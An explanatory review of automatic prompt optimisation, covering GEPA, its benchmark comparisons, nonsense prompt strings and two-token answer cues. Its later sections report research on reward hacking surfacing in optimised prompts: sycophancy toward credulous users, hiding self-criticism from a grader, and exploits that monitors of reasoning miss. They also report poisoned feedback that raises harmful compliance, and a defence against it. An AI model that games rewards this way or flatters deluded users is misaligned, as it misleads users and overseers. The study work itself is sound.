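A model can be poor at predicting its behaviour and still choose good prompts. It only has to rank the prompts correctly, not predict that one will score 72% and another 80%. General knowledge is often enough for this, such as the fact that most models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning. Claude improved two of three minimal prompts without seeing any questions, which may have required only this kind of knowledge.

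General knowledge is less useful when a prompt's effect depends on the model, as it does for many prompts that APE and AutoPrompt found. A model that could identify such prompts in advance would have information about itself that an outsider would struggle to guess.

### A test with 5,014 prompts

A direct test would give a model a fixed set of prompts with known accuracies and ask it to rank them. *BoLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026) already provides suitable data. It reports Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 with each of 5,014 prompts. Qwen3-14B wrote most of the prompts itself, and the researchers added well-known ones from other work, including APE and OPRO. Three of the prompts show how widely the scores vary.

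| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Write the solution in a concise, technical style typical of advanced mathematics." | 81.0% |
| "Break down the problem into smaller subproblems and solve each one sequentially." | 71.6% |
| "Provide only the final answer without any explanation or intermediate steps." | 37.4% |

Anyone familiar with language models could guess that the third prompt would do badly. Choosing between the first two is harder, because both sound sensible and the second resembles standard advice. The first prompt probably succeeded because Chew and colleagues cut off every answer after 1,024 tokens. A concise solution fits within that limit, while a long one may be cut off before it reaches the answer. The researchers note that the best prompt could change with a different limit.

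The test could work as follows.

1. Pair up the prompts so that no prompt appears twice, and keep the pairs whose accuracies differ by at least five points.
2. Tell Qwen3-14B about the task, the token limit and the other settings, and ask which prompt in each pair will give it more correct answers. Ask again with the prompts in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever comes first.
3. Ask the same question about language models in general.
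4. Ask other models to predict which prompt will work better on Qwen3-14B.
5. Measure the accuracy of some of the prompts on other models, to see how far the same prompts work everywhere.

Step 1 is necessary because small differences in accuracy are unreliable. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The top scorer among 5,014 prompts probably owes part of its score to chance, so asking the model to name the single best prompt would be a poor test. Step 2 has to include the token limit, or the model would be predicting the results of a different experiment. The other settings need checking too, because the main text of *BoLT* describes prompts without worked examples, while its appendix describes prompts with four.

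A random choice would be right in half of the pairs. If Qwen picked the better prompt in 75% of pairs, both when asked about itself and when asked about models in general, it would be a useful judge of prompts but would show no sign of self-knowledge. If it scored 75% when asked about itself but 60% when asked about models in general, and other models also scored only 60%, that would be good evidence that Qwen has some self-knowledge. The most informative pairs would be those in which one prompt works better on Qwen and the other works better on most other models, because an answer based on general knowledge would then be wrong.

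For practical use, the test should also record the average accuracy of the prompts the model picks. A model might choose correctly in most pairs by avoiding prompts that forbid showing any working, but do no better than chance among the sensible ones. Such a model could discard the worst candidates before a search, but the search would still need labelled questions to find the best of the rest.

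## GEPA: prompts improved by reflection, and what they reveal about the reward

A model that can't predict which prompt will suit it has to test prompts, and every trial costs money. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) tries to learn more from each trial. A trial produces a single-number score and a record of the model's reasoning, the documents it looked up, its answer, and sometimes an error message. GEPA gives this record to a language model, which looks for the causes of success and failure and revises the prompt.

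ProTeGi and TextGrad had already used written criticism to revise prompts. With GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues added a new rule for deciding which prompts to keep, and compared it with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Because GEPA's prompts are in ordinary English, other researchers have used them to find out what a model learns from a reward, including when the reward is flawed.

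### One round of GEPA

GEPA can improve a system that uses several prompts. A question-answering system, for example, might have one for writing search queries, one for summarising the results and one for answering. GEPA starts with a pool of one version of the system, usually with very short prompts, and repeats these steps.

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and one of its prompts to revise.
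2. Run the candidate on a small batch of training questions. Record the reasoning, searches, answers and scores, along with any text that the scoring program produces.
3. Show a model the prompt and this record, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it if its average score is no higher.
5. Otherwise, score it on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.

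When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best average on the validation questions.

To answer HotpotQA's multi-document questions, the system searches twice. The starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is about a page long. It includes the observation that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and an instruction to look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question. In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the region's population. Much of the added text is information about the task rather than better phrasing.

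### Three prompts and three questions

Many earlier methods continue from the prompts with the highest average scores. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that reached the highest score on at least one validation question. In this invented example, each score might be the share of a question's instructions that the answer followed.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
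| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

A has the highest score on the first two questions and B has the highest on the third, so the search keeps both. It drops C, even though C's average is well above B's, because A does better than C on every question. B seems to contain something useful for questions like the third. A search that kept the two best averages would have kept A and C, and lost whatever helped B on the third question.

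GEPA drops a prompt that ties for the best score on a question if another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. For example, a prompt scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would tie with A on the first question, but GEPA would drop it because A scores higher on the other two.

To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA draws one of the survivors at random with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

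where f_k is the number of questions on which prompt k has the highest score, alone or tied. Here the probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. A poor prompt can top a question by luck and use up some trials, but it is unlikely to become the final choice, which depends on the average.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always revising the best prompt so far raised this to 54.9%, a beam search with four prompts reached 54.0%, and GEPA's rule reached 61.3%. Dumitrescu and colleagues built an agent that develops a single line of prompts. On one task, every later revision inherited an unhelpful instruction, whereas GEPA could have continued from another candidate in its varied pool.

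### Against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

For reinforcement learning, the comparison used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Automate-CoT applies a similar idea to the choice of worked examples. MIPROv2, the strongest existing prompt optimiser according to Agrawal and colleagues, searches for instructions and worked examples together.

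The table gives test scores in per cent for Qwen3 8B. In HoVer, the system checks claims against several Wikipedia articles. In PUPA, it gets help from an outside model while trying not to reveal the user's personal details. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
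| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks and GRPO on five. Its leads over GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer were far too large to be due to chance, but its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than a point. On AIME, GRPO led by six points, or about two of the 30 problems.

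According to the paper's abstract, GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer trial runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. The search continued to 3,593 runs because nobody could know at run 678 that no better prompt would follow. GEPA's full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. HotpotQA has 300 validation questions, so 6,871 runs allow at most 22 full validations, whereas a full OPRO search can score 1,600 instructions on its smaller sample. GEPA therefore depends on writing good revisions. It read the records of only 79 to 737 training runs before reaching its best performance.

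The comparison favours GEPA when trials are scarce, but it doesn't show which method would win with many more. Agrawal and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often uses hundreds of thousands of runs. The comparison also doesn't show that GEPA works because it reads the record. Chen's simpler control, which never showed the model its errors, matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 Mini.

The prompts GEPA found with Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average from 53.0% to 62.0%. MIPROv2 reached 58.7% by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Prompts full of information about the task should help any model that can follow them, but Dumitrescu and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions for PUPA helped GPT-4.1 Mini and not Qwen3.5-9B.

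### How much of the gain is formatting?

HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so "He was born in Paris" scores zero when the reference is "Paris". *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for GPT-4.1 Mini. The model scored 39.2% on the validation questions with the starting prompts. Instructions to keep answers brief raised this to 65.7%, and a rule that the model must always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. GEPA's published test score with the same model is 69.0%, so two simple rules can match GEPA's biggest gain.

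Formatting rules also helped on MATH-500. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt tells the model to write only the boxed answer after its reasoning and to give exact values instead of decimals. With these rules, some answers that had nearly matched the reference now matched it, and the average response time fell from 66 seconds to 46. The result comes from a single search, so another run might gain more or less.

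These gains have practical value because a program that reads the answers needs them in the right format. They are weaker evidence that the model has become better at finding facts or solving problems.

### FAPO's 15 wins out of 18

FAPO, short for Fully Automated Prompt Optimization, uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to improve a system. The agent runs the system, finds the step where errors begin and edits the prompts. If editing prompts seems insufficient, it can change the system itself. Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on the same six benchmarks, using three models and three searches for each combination of model and benchmark. FAPO had the higher average in 15 of the 18 combinations.

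| What FAPO changed | Benchmarks | Comparisons won | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | HotpotQA, LiveBench-Math, AIME, PUPA | 9 of 12 | 4.3 points |
| Prompts and system | HoVer, IFBench | 6 of 6 | 33.8 points |

On HoVer, FAPO added searches. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that edits the model's finished answers to satisfy the instructions. GEPA only rewrites prompts, so the 15 wins overstate FAPO's advantage as a prompt optimiser. The nine wins out of 12 are a better guide, and in six of those nine the gap exceeded the variation between searches. GEPA led on AIME with all three models, but by less than five points each time.

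The experiment also reproduced GEPA's original gain of about 30 points on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, but the gain on AIME was less than two points, compared with ten in the original paper. With the newer GPT-5.4 Mini, GEPA raised the HotpotQA score by less than a point, while FAPO raised it by 14, so GEPA had missed better prompts.

Other 2026 studies found methods that match or beat GEPA. Dumitrescu and colleagues compared GEPA with their single-prompt agent on business tasks, giving both the same optimiser model and similar budgets. The agent scored 4 to 19 points higher on three of the four tasks where either method changed the prompt. *AdaGEPA* (2026) tests a version of GEPA that allocates its feedback differently. When both versions started from the same good prompt on a dialogue task, the original gained 3.2 points and the adaptive version gained 3.0.

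### Prompts written by translation experts

Most studies compare optimised prompts with simple starting prompts. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, used prompts by experts at Smartling, a translation company, as the comparison. They also tested minimal prompts that name the inputs and outputs, which served as GEPA's starting point. Five models did three tasks:

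- **Terminology.** Correct a translation so that it uses the customer's glossary.
- **Translation.** Translate a text, following a glossary and style guide where available.
- **Quality assessment.** Find the errors in a translation and classify their type and severity.

For terminology, the clearest difference was in the percentage of glossary terms that appeared in the corrected text. The table gives this percentage for a version of the system that finds, corrects and checks terms in three separate stages.

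| Model | Expert prompts | Minimal prompts | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82 | 78 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74 | 76 | 82 |

GEPA's lead over the next-best prompts was statistically significant for both GPT models and Qwen. But the researchers ran GEPA with three scoring rules, and the table shows the best of the three test results, which favours GEPA. With a single prompt for the whole task, the expert prompts scored within three points of GEPA's for every model. Overall translation quality hardly differed either way.

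For translation, the expert prompts scored best with GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini, while the automatic prompts scored best with GPT-4.1 Mini. The expert prompts' lead over GEPA's was significant only with Gemini. For quality assessment, the expert prompts were better at detecting errors, and GEPA's were better at classifying them.

GEPA used data that professional linguists had to label, including about 1,600 training and validation examples for terminology, while an expert can in principle write a prompt without any labeled examples. The researchers ran GEPA on the setting with the shortest search, so a longer search might have done better. They also never started GEPA from an expert's prompt. According to Slator, which covers the translation industry, they suggest trying this kind of combination of GEPA and expert-written prompts next.

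### Rewards with a deliberate flaw

GEPA raises whatever score it receives, whether or not a higher score is desirable. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for a prompt that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The resulting prompt mixes the instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

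A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. People can't read what the model has learned, because it is stored in the weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on flawed rewards in three settings to see whether the exploit would appear in the prompt.

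- **Hinted MMLU.** The model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it, and the reward goes to the wrong answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy.** A user asks about a delusional idea, and notes on past conversations show whether this person trusts AI uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible replies to sceptical ones.
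- **Word Chain.** The model links two words through common phrases, then lists possible faults in its answer. The grader reads this list, so admitting a fault can lower the reward.

APE had found an exploit by accident in its rhyming task, where returning the original word earned full marks.

Biddulph and Carroll used Qwen3-30B-A3B to do the tasks and three frontier models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to revise the prompts. They also trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can easily miss them.

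### How often the exploit appeared in the prompt

GPT-5 judged whether each prompt explicitly described the exploit. The table covers prompts that led Qwen to exploit the flaw in more than about 20% of the cases where it could, including prompts from the middle of a search. Its figures are derived from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Setting | Prompts that caused hacking | Prompts that described the exploit |
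|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 576 | 573 (99%) |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 39 | 34 (87%) |
| Word Chain | 60 | 29 (48%) |

The descriptions are often blunt. One prompt for Word Chain includes the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." A sycophancy prompt sorts users into believers and sceptics and gives a separate script for each.

Word Chain's figure is lower partly because a model may leave out self-criticism without being told to. At high hacking rates, the judge found the exploit in 93% of its checks on Word Chain prompts from searches that had asked for exploits. It found the exploit in about 1% of its checks on reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning.

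The frontier models seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking, so Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for it in three of the four versions of the experiment, which made the prompts more likely to describe exploits. On Hinted MMLU, ordinary GEPA, which didn't include this request, did about as well. In each of the other two settings, only one ordinary run produced frequent hacking, and in Word Chain the hacking rate with that run's prompts was 32%. Most of the evidence from these two settings therefore comes from searches in which the models were asked for exploits. That evidence is still useful for checking a reward before training on it.

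The comparison with written reasoning also depends on the judge. In Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 found the exploit in 45% of the reasoning from the models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the prompts, probably because an instruction is easier to interpret than a passing remark.

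### Removing the exploit

An exploit in a prompt is easy to delete. Biddulph and Carroll described the exploit to Gemini 3 Pro and had it remove the matching passages while leaving the useful instructions. In all three settings, hacking and the score on the flawed reward fell, while performance on the intended task improved. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the true reward, which measures performance on the intended task from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

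Someone who doesn't know the exploit in advance has a harder job. When Gemini had only a general definition of reward hacking, it did about as well in the first two settings, but in Word Chain the hacking rate fell only to 43%. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the user asked for criticism.

Deleting the main passage can also leave indirect cues behind. One sycophancy prompt still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model used it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often.

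Shorter prompts are easier to check. Biddulph and Carroll split prompts into small pieces, had a model propose which to remove, and tested each shorter version. Prompts could lose more than half their length while keeping 95% of the reward, and they still described the exploit.

### A teacher trained by reinforcement learning

GEPA usually earned less reward than reinforcement learning, so it could miss an exploit that training would find. Biddulph and Carroll therefore used their trained Qwen as a teacher. For each example, the optimiser model received the answers and rewards of both the teacher and the untrained Qwen. It had to write instructions that would make the untrained model behave like the teacher. If this works, the prompt describes what the teacher learned in a form people can read.

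The teacher helped most in Word Chain, where it raised the reward by 0.18 on the same 0-to-1 scale. It made no significant difference in the other two settings, although the sycophancy experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Showing the optimiser the teacher's reasoning as well did not significantly help in any setting. Training the teacher also took 20 to 160 times as many answers as GEPA did.

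The main objection is that the prompt may not capture everything the teacher learned. In two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning. The missing part could be a harmless skill that is hard to put into words or a second exploit, and we can't tell which from the prompt. Even a prompt that earned the same reward would show only one strategy that the reward encourages, which might not be the one the teacher learned.

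A prompt also doesn't need to mention what the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the request for self-criticism was weaker and Qwen rarely criticised its answers under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't mention avoiding criticism. Some banned weak links and required exactly three words. When Qwen couldn't satisfy both requirements, it typically used a weak link without mentioning the weakness.

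These results also depend on having a language model write the prompt. A gradient search on the same flawed rewards might find an equally effective string of tokens that nobody could interpret.

### Poisoned feedback

Someone could also corrupt the reward on purpose. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can influence the questions or feedback used in prompt optimisation but cannot access the model's weights. They tested TextGrad and Trace, an optimiser that revises prompts quite differently, mostly with GPT-4.1, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. They did not test GEPA, but it also revises prompts using scores and recorded text.

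Manipulated feedback raised the rate of harmful compliance by up to 48 percentage points, far more than harmful questions alone did, even though the optimiser was still instructed to make the model helpful. Harmful questions alone had almost no effect when the helpfulness score also reflected safety, but they raised the rate by 16 and 18 points under two other scores that separated helpfulness from safety more strictly.

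The researchers also tested a defence against questions that contain fake feedback. It marks the user's text so that the optimiser can distinguish it from real feedback. This reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. Each figure comes from a single run and uses the worst prompt that appeared at any step. The defence can't help if the attacker controls the real scores, so anyone using an outside scoring service needs some other way to check the scores.

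## Nonsense strings and two-token cues that change a model's behaviour

People can read GEPA's prompts and usually work out why they help. That is much harder with AutoPrompt's string for judging film reviews, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". But researchers can study such a string by deleting, swapping or moving its tokens and measuring the effect.

### Taking a nonsense prompt apart

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, had language models continue passages from Wikipedia, then ran a gradient-guided search for ten tokens that would make the model produce exactly the same continuation. One passage ended with a critic's name, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The search found a string that begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184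 critics", ends with the same quotation mark, and makes the model produce the same sentence.

The main results come from 208 of these strings for Pythia-6.9B. The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings, which lost 2.6 of their ten tokens on average. The search always produces ten tokens, so some of them are probably filler. In the film example, "proper", "SP" and "184" could go, but "critics" had to stay.

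The last token could almost never be removed. It usually leads naturally into the first word of the continuation, as an opening quotation mark leads into a quotation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each token in the shortened strings with each of 10,000 common ones. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such replacements was 303 but the median was only 15, because some tokens had a great many. These tokens are fillers, meaning that the position needs a token but it hardly matters which one. Other tokens act as keywords and can be replaced by only a few others, often with a related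 meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword can change the output in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

The same tests had similar effects on the original Wikipedia passages. These averaged 39 tokens, and the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token was again the most important, and the rest included both fillers and keywords. The nonsense strings therefore seem to work because of how a model processes any text, rather than because of a special response to gibberish.

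The researchers could shorten 86% of the strings for Pythia-12B but only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six models with instruction training. Each string had to make the model reproduce just one sentence, whereas an AutoPrompt prompt has to work for thousands of reviews, so its effect may be spread differently across its tokens.

### Rare words and unusual internal activity

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied similar strings on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its strings would contain no word fragments. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search produced a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. Removing the full stop changed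 the model's behaviour most in both the original sentence and the string.

Across the models, the most influential tokens were mainly punctuation and nouns, as in ordinary prompts. But the search favoured tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that training has adjusted these tokens less, which could make them stand out during the search, but they did not test this explanation.

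The strings also produce distinctive activity inside the model. A simple classifier could tell them from ordinary prompts with high accuracy using only a few of the model's internal values. To test whether nonsense works through a mechanism of its own, the researchers set those values to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In most layers, the change was about as large for ordinary prompts as for nonsense, so nonsense doesn't seem to depend on these values more than ordinary text does.

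### Why a search ends up with nonsense

The usual search objective has no term for readability, and Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that this omission produces the gibberish. To find a prompt q that leads to a desired answer a, they add to the usual loss a second term for the probability of the prompt itself:

$$L(q)=-\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(q)$$

In an invented example, a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and a nonsense string gives it 0.9. With the first term alone, the string has the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.69. But if the model gives the question itself a probability of 10⁻¹² and the string 10⁻⁴⁰, then with both terms the question has a much lower loss, 28.3 against 92.2. GReaTer's fluency term has a similar purpose.

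The researchers tested this on questions and answers with Llama 3.2 1B. Without the second term, Greedy Coordinate Gradient often found strings that made the answer far more probable than the real question did. With the term, searches that started from random tokens still didn't produce readable prompts. A method that did much better starts from a question that a second model has written backwards from the answer, then makes small random edits and tends to keep those that improve the combined objective. Its prompts were the most fluent in the comparison, and they made the answer only slightly less probable than the real questions did. So readable prompts that work nearly as well as the real questions can exist even when a token-by-token search doesn't find them.

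### The best prompt for a biased coin

Even a perfect search can return an odd prompt. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models that predict sequences of ones and zeros, like the results of coin flips. Because there were only two symbols and the prompts were short, the researchers could try every possible prompt and be certain which was best.

In one experiment, half the training sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The task was to make the model predict flips of the 70% coin. The best prompt was all heads, rather than the more obvious choice of a typical sample from that coin, with about 70% heads.

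The reason is that the prompt only has to tell the model which coin is in use. For an ideal predictor, the probability of the 70% coin after a prompt with h heads and t tails is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{t}}$$

Each tail counts as evidence for the 20% coin, which produces tails more often. For prompts of three flips, the formula gives these results.

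| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads and a tail | 82% | 61% |
| Three heads | 98% | 69% |

The all-heads prompt brings the prediction closer to 70%, even though a coin with a 70% chance of heads would produce ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time.

The best prompt also depends on the training data. If every possible bias were equally common among the training coins, an ideal predictor would give heads a probability of 92% after ten heads and 67% after seven heads and three tails, so the typical sample would now be the better prompt. Someone who knows the task but not the training data can't tell which prompt to use.

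In a second experiment, which resembles prompting with worked examples, Wenliang and colleagues trained models on records of players with different levels of skill, who repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each record contained eight moves from one game, followed by 300 moves by the same player in a new game. The eight moves served as a prompt to make the model play the new game well. The best sequences from the exhaustive search were better prompts than moves by an expert player. These sequences explored little and mostly stayed with the machine that paid more. So correct demonstrations of a task aren't necessarily the most effective examples of it.

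These models are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers don't claim that the results predict how large models behave. They also ran a small test on language models with film reviews. The best prompt's sentiment did not always match that of the reviews it was meant to predict. Many prompts scored almost equally well, so the winner depended heavily on which reviews they used. They needed about 1,700 reviews to identify the best prompt half of the time. A strange prompt may therefore win partly by chance, as the Star Trek prompt probably did.

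### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Some effective text is ordinary but means almost nothing. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first one or two tokens of a model's response and had the model generate the rest. OPRO had also put its phrases at the start of the response on PaLM 2-L. Wang, Dravid and colleagues used base models, which are trained to continue text but have no later training to follow instructions or solve problems.

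The search for an opening, or cue, needs no correct answers.

1. Find the 20 openings that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 100 maths problems.
2. With each opening in place, sample 16 responses to each of 30 problems.
3. Choose the opening whose final answers agree most.

The measure of agreement is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a. H is 0 if all 16 agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 2 bits if they split evenly between four. For Olmo-3-7B, H averaged 1.46 bits with no fixed opening and 0.44 bits with the winning opening, which is a full stop and a blank line (one token) followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the winning opening was "Alright" and a comma.

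When Wang and colleagues tested 500 openings on Olmo, this method selected one that scored within 1.1 points of the best. The method could still fail, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

They also adapted GEPA to write openings, with GPT-4.1 Mini proposing the revisions. Unlike the cue search, GEPA received the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AMC 23 and AIME 2024.

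| Model | Opening | Tokens | MATH-500 | AMC 23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 0 | 42.2 | 30.9 | 12.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GEPA | 9 | 67.0 | 43.0 | 9.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | "Okay" cue | 2 | 77.9 | 59.5 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0 | 72.2 | 46.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | GEPA | 64 | 79.3 | 59.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Alright" cue | 2 | 86.6 | 72.1 | 30.0 |

GEPA's opening for Olmo was "Let's analyze the problem carefully." Its opening for Qwen begins "Alright, let's analyze the problem carefully and methodically" and continues with a promise of clear steps, precise calculations and a thorough check of the result. The Qwen opening starts with the same two tokens as the cue, apart from a leading space, but scored seven points lower on MATH-500 than the cue alone. The rest of the opening may have lowered the score.

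The researchers ran GEPA only once per model, so another run might have found a better opening. GEPA was also limited to 5,000 trial runs and chose its winner using just 40 problems, while the cue search sampled 20 × 30 × 16 = 9,600 responses. The cues beat these two openings, but the results don't show that the cue search is generally better than GEPA.

Random tokens don't have the same effect. With ten random openings, Olmo scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, compared with about 42% with no opening. The cue also made responses longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings led to responses twice as long but lower scores than with no opening.

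### How much of reinforcement learning's gain is in the opening?

With the cue, Olmo did slightly better on MATH-500 than a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths, which scored 75.0%. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the cue's probability from 14% to 65% in Olmo. Supplying the cue to the already trained version added only 0.3 points. With a differently worded prompt, however, that version scored 52.8% without a cue and 77.5% with one, so even a trained model can depend on a good opening when the prompt's format changes.

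On harder problems, the opening accounts for less of the gain from reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Starting every response with "Alright" raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 19.3%. When the researchers used the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed, and let the base model choose the rest, accuracy rose to 18.4%. Most of the improvement came from choices later in the response, which a fixed opening cannot supply.

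### Chicken, ducks and a goose

"Okay" often comes before good mathematics in Olmo's training data, although the word itself contains no advice about mathematics. One late stage of training included many synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions generated by models), and 83% of them began with "Okay". A model trained on such text will tend to follow "Okay" with careful reasoning.

To test whether the data caused the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated that stage of training. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. "Okay" still gave 38.3%, probably because the model had learned the association at an earlier stage. The researchers also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions instead of solutions. After training on this version, the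 model responded to the cue by writing another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

The same approach worked on an instruction. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. "Think step by step" scored 15% on the same model. Both scores are low, but the meaningless phrase had become at least as useful as the standard one. A phrase's effect can depend on the kind of text that followed it in training as well as on its meaning, which may help to explain the large differences in OPRO's results between phrases that mean nearly the same thing.

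The explanation may not extend to every model. The researchers found no effective cue for Llama 3.1 8B among the openings they tested. They edited the training data of only two models, Olmo and SmolLM3. Both were trained on synthetic reasoning traces, which could make the effect unusually strong.

### Would a model choose such a prompt for itself?

A model asked for good advice is unlikely to propose a nonsense string or a bare "Okay", but this is an inference, because none of these experiments asked a model to choose between such text and sensible advice. Advice normally describes the task or a way of doing it, and neither a string of fillers nor "Okay" does that. GEPA's results fit this inference. GPT-4.1 Mini had to write "the first few tokens" of a response, with no limit on length, and the winning openings were sentences about analysing the problem carefully. A model may also be unable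 to recognise the best prompt, since the coin experiments suggest that doing so can require knowledge of the training data that the task doesn't supply.

The inference is weaker for cues than for nonsense strings, because Olmo already begins about 14% of its responses to maths problems with the "Okay" cue. The cue search succeeded by sampling what the model tends to write and checking whether the answers agreed, rather than by asking it to recommend a cue.

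A model can also write nonsense on request. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5-27B to write prompts unrelated to the task. In one experiment, they told it to write gibberish with just enough English to set the answer's format. A program tested the prompts on labelled questions, and the model then wrote variations on the best ones. When the same model answered GPQA's science questions, the selected gibberish scored 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for irrelevant but readable prompts and 41.1% for the best of seven standard prompts.

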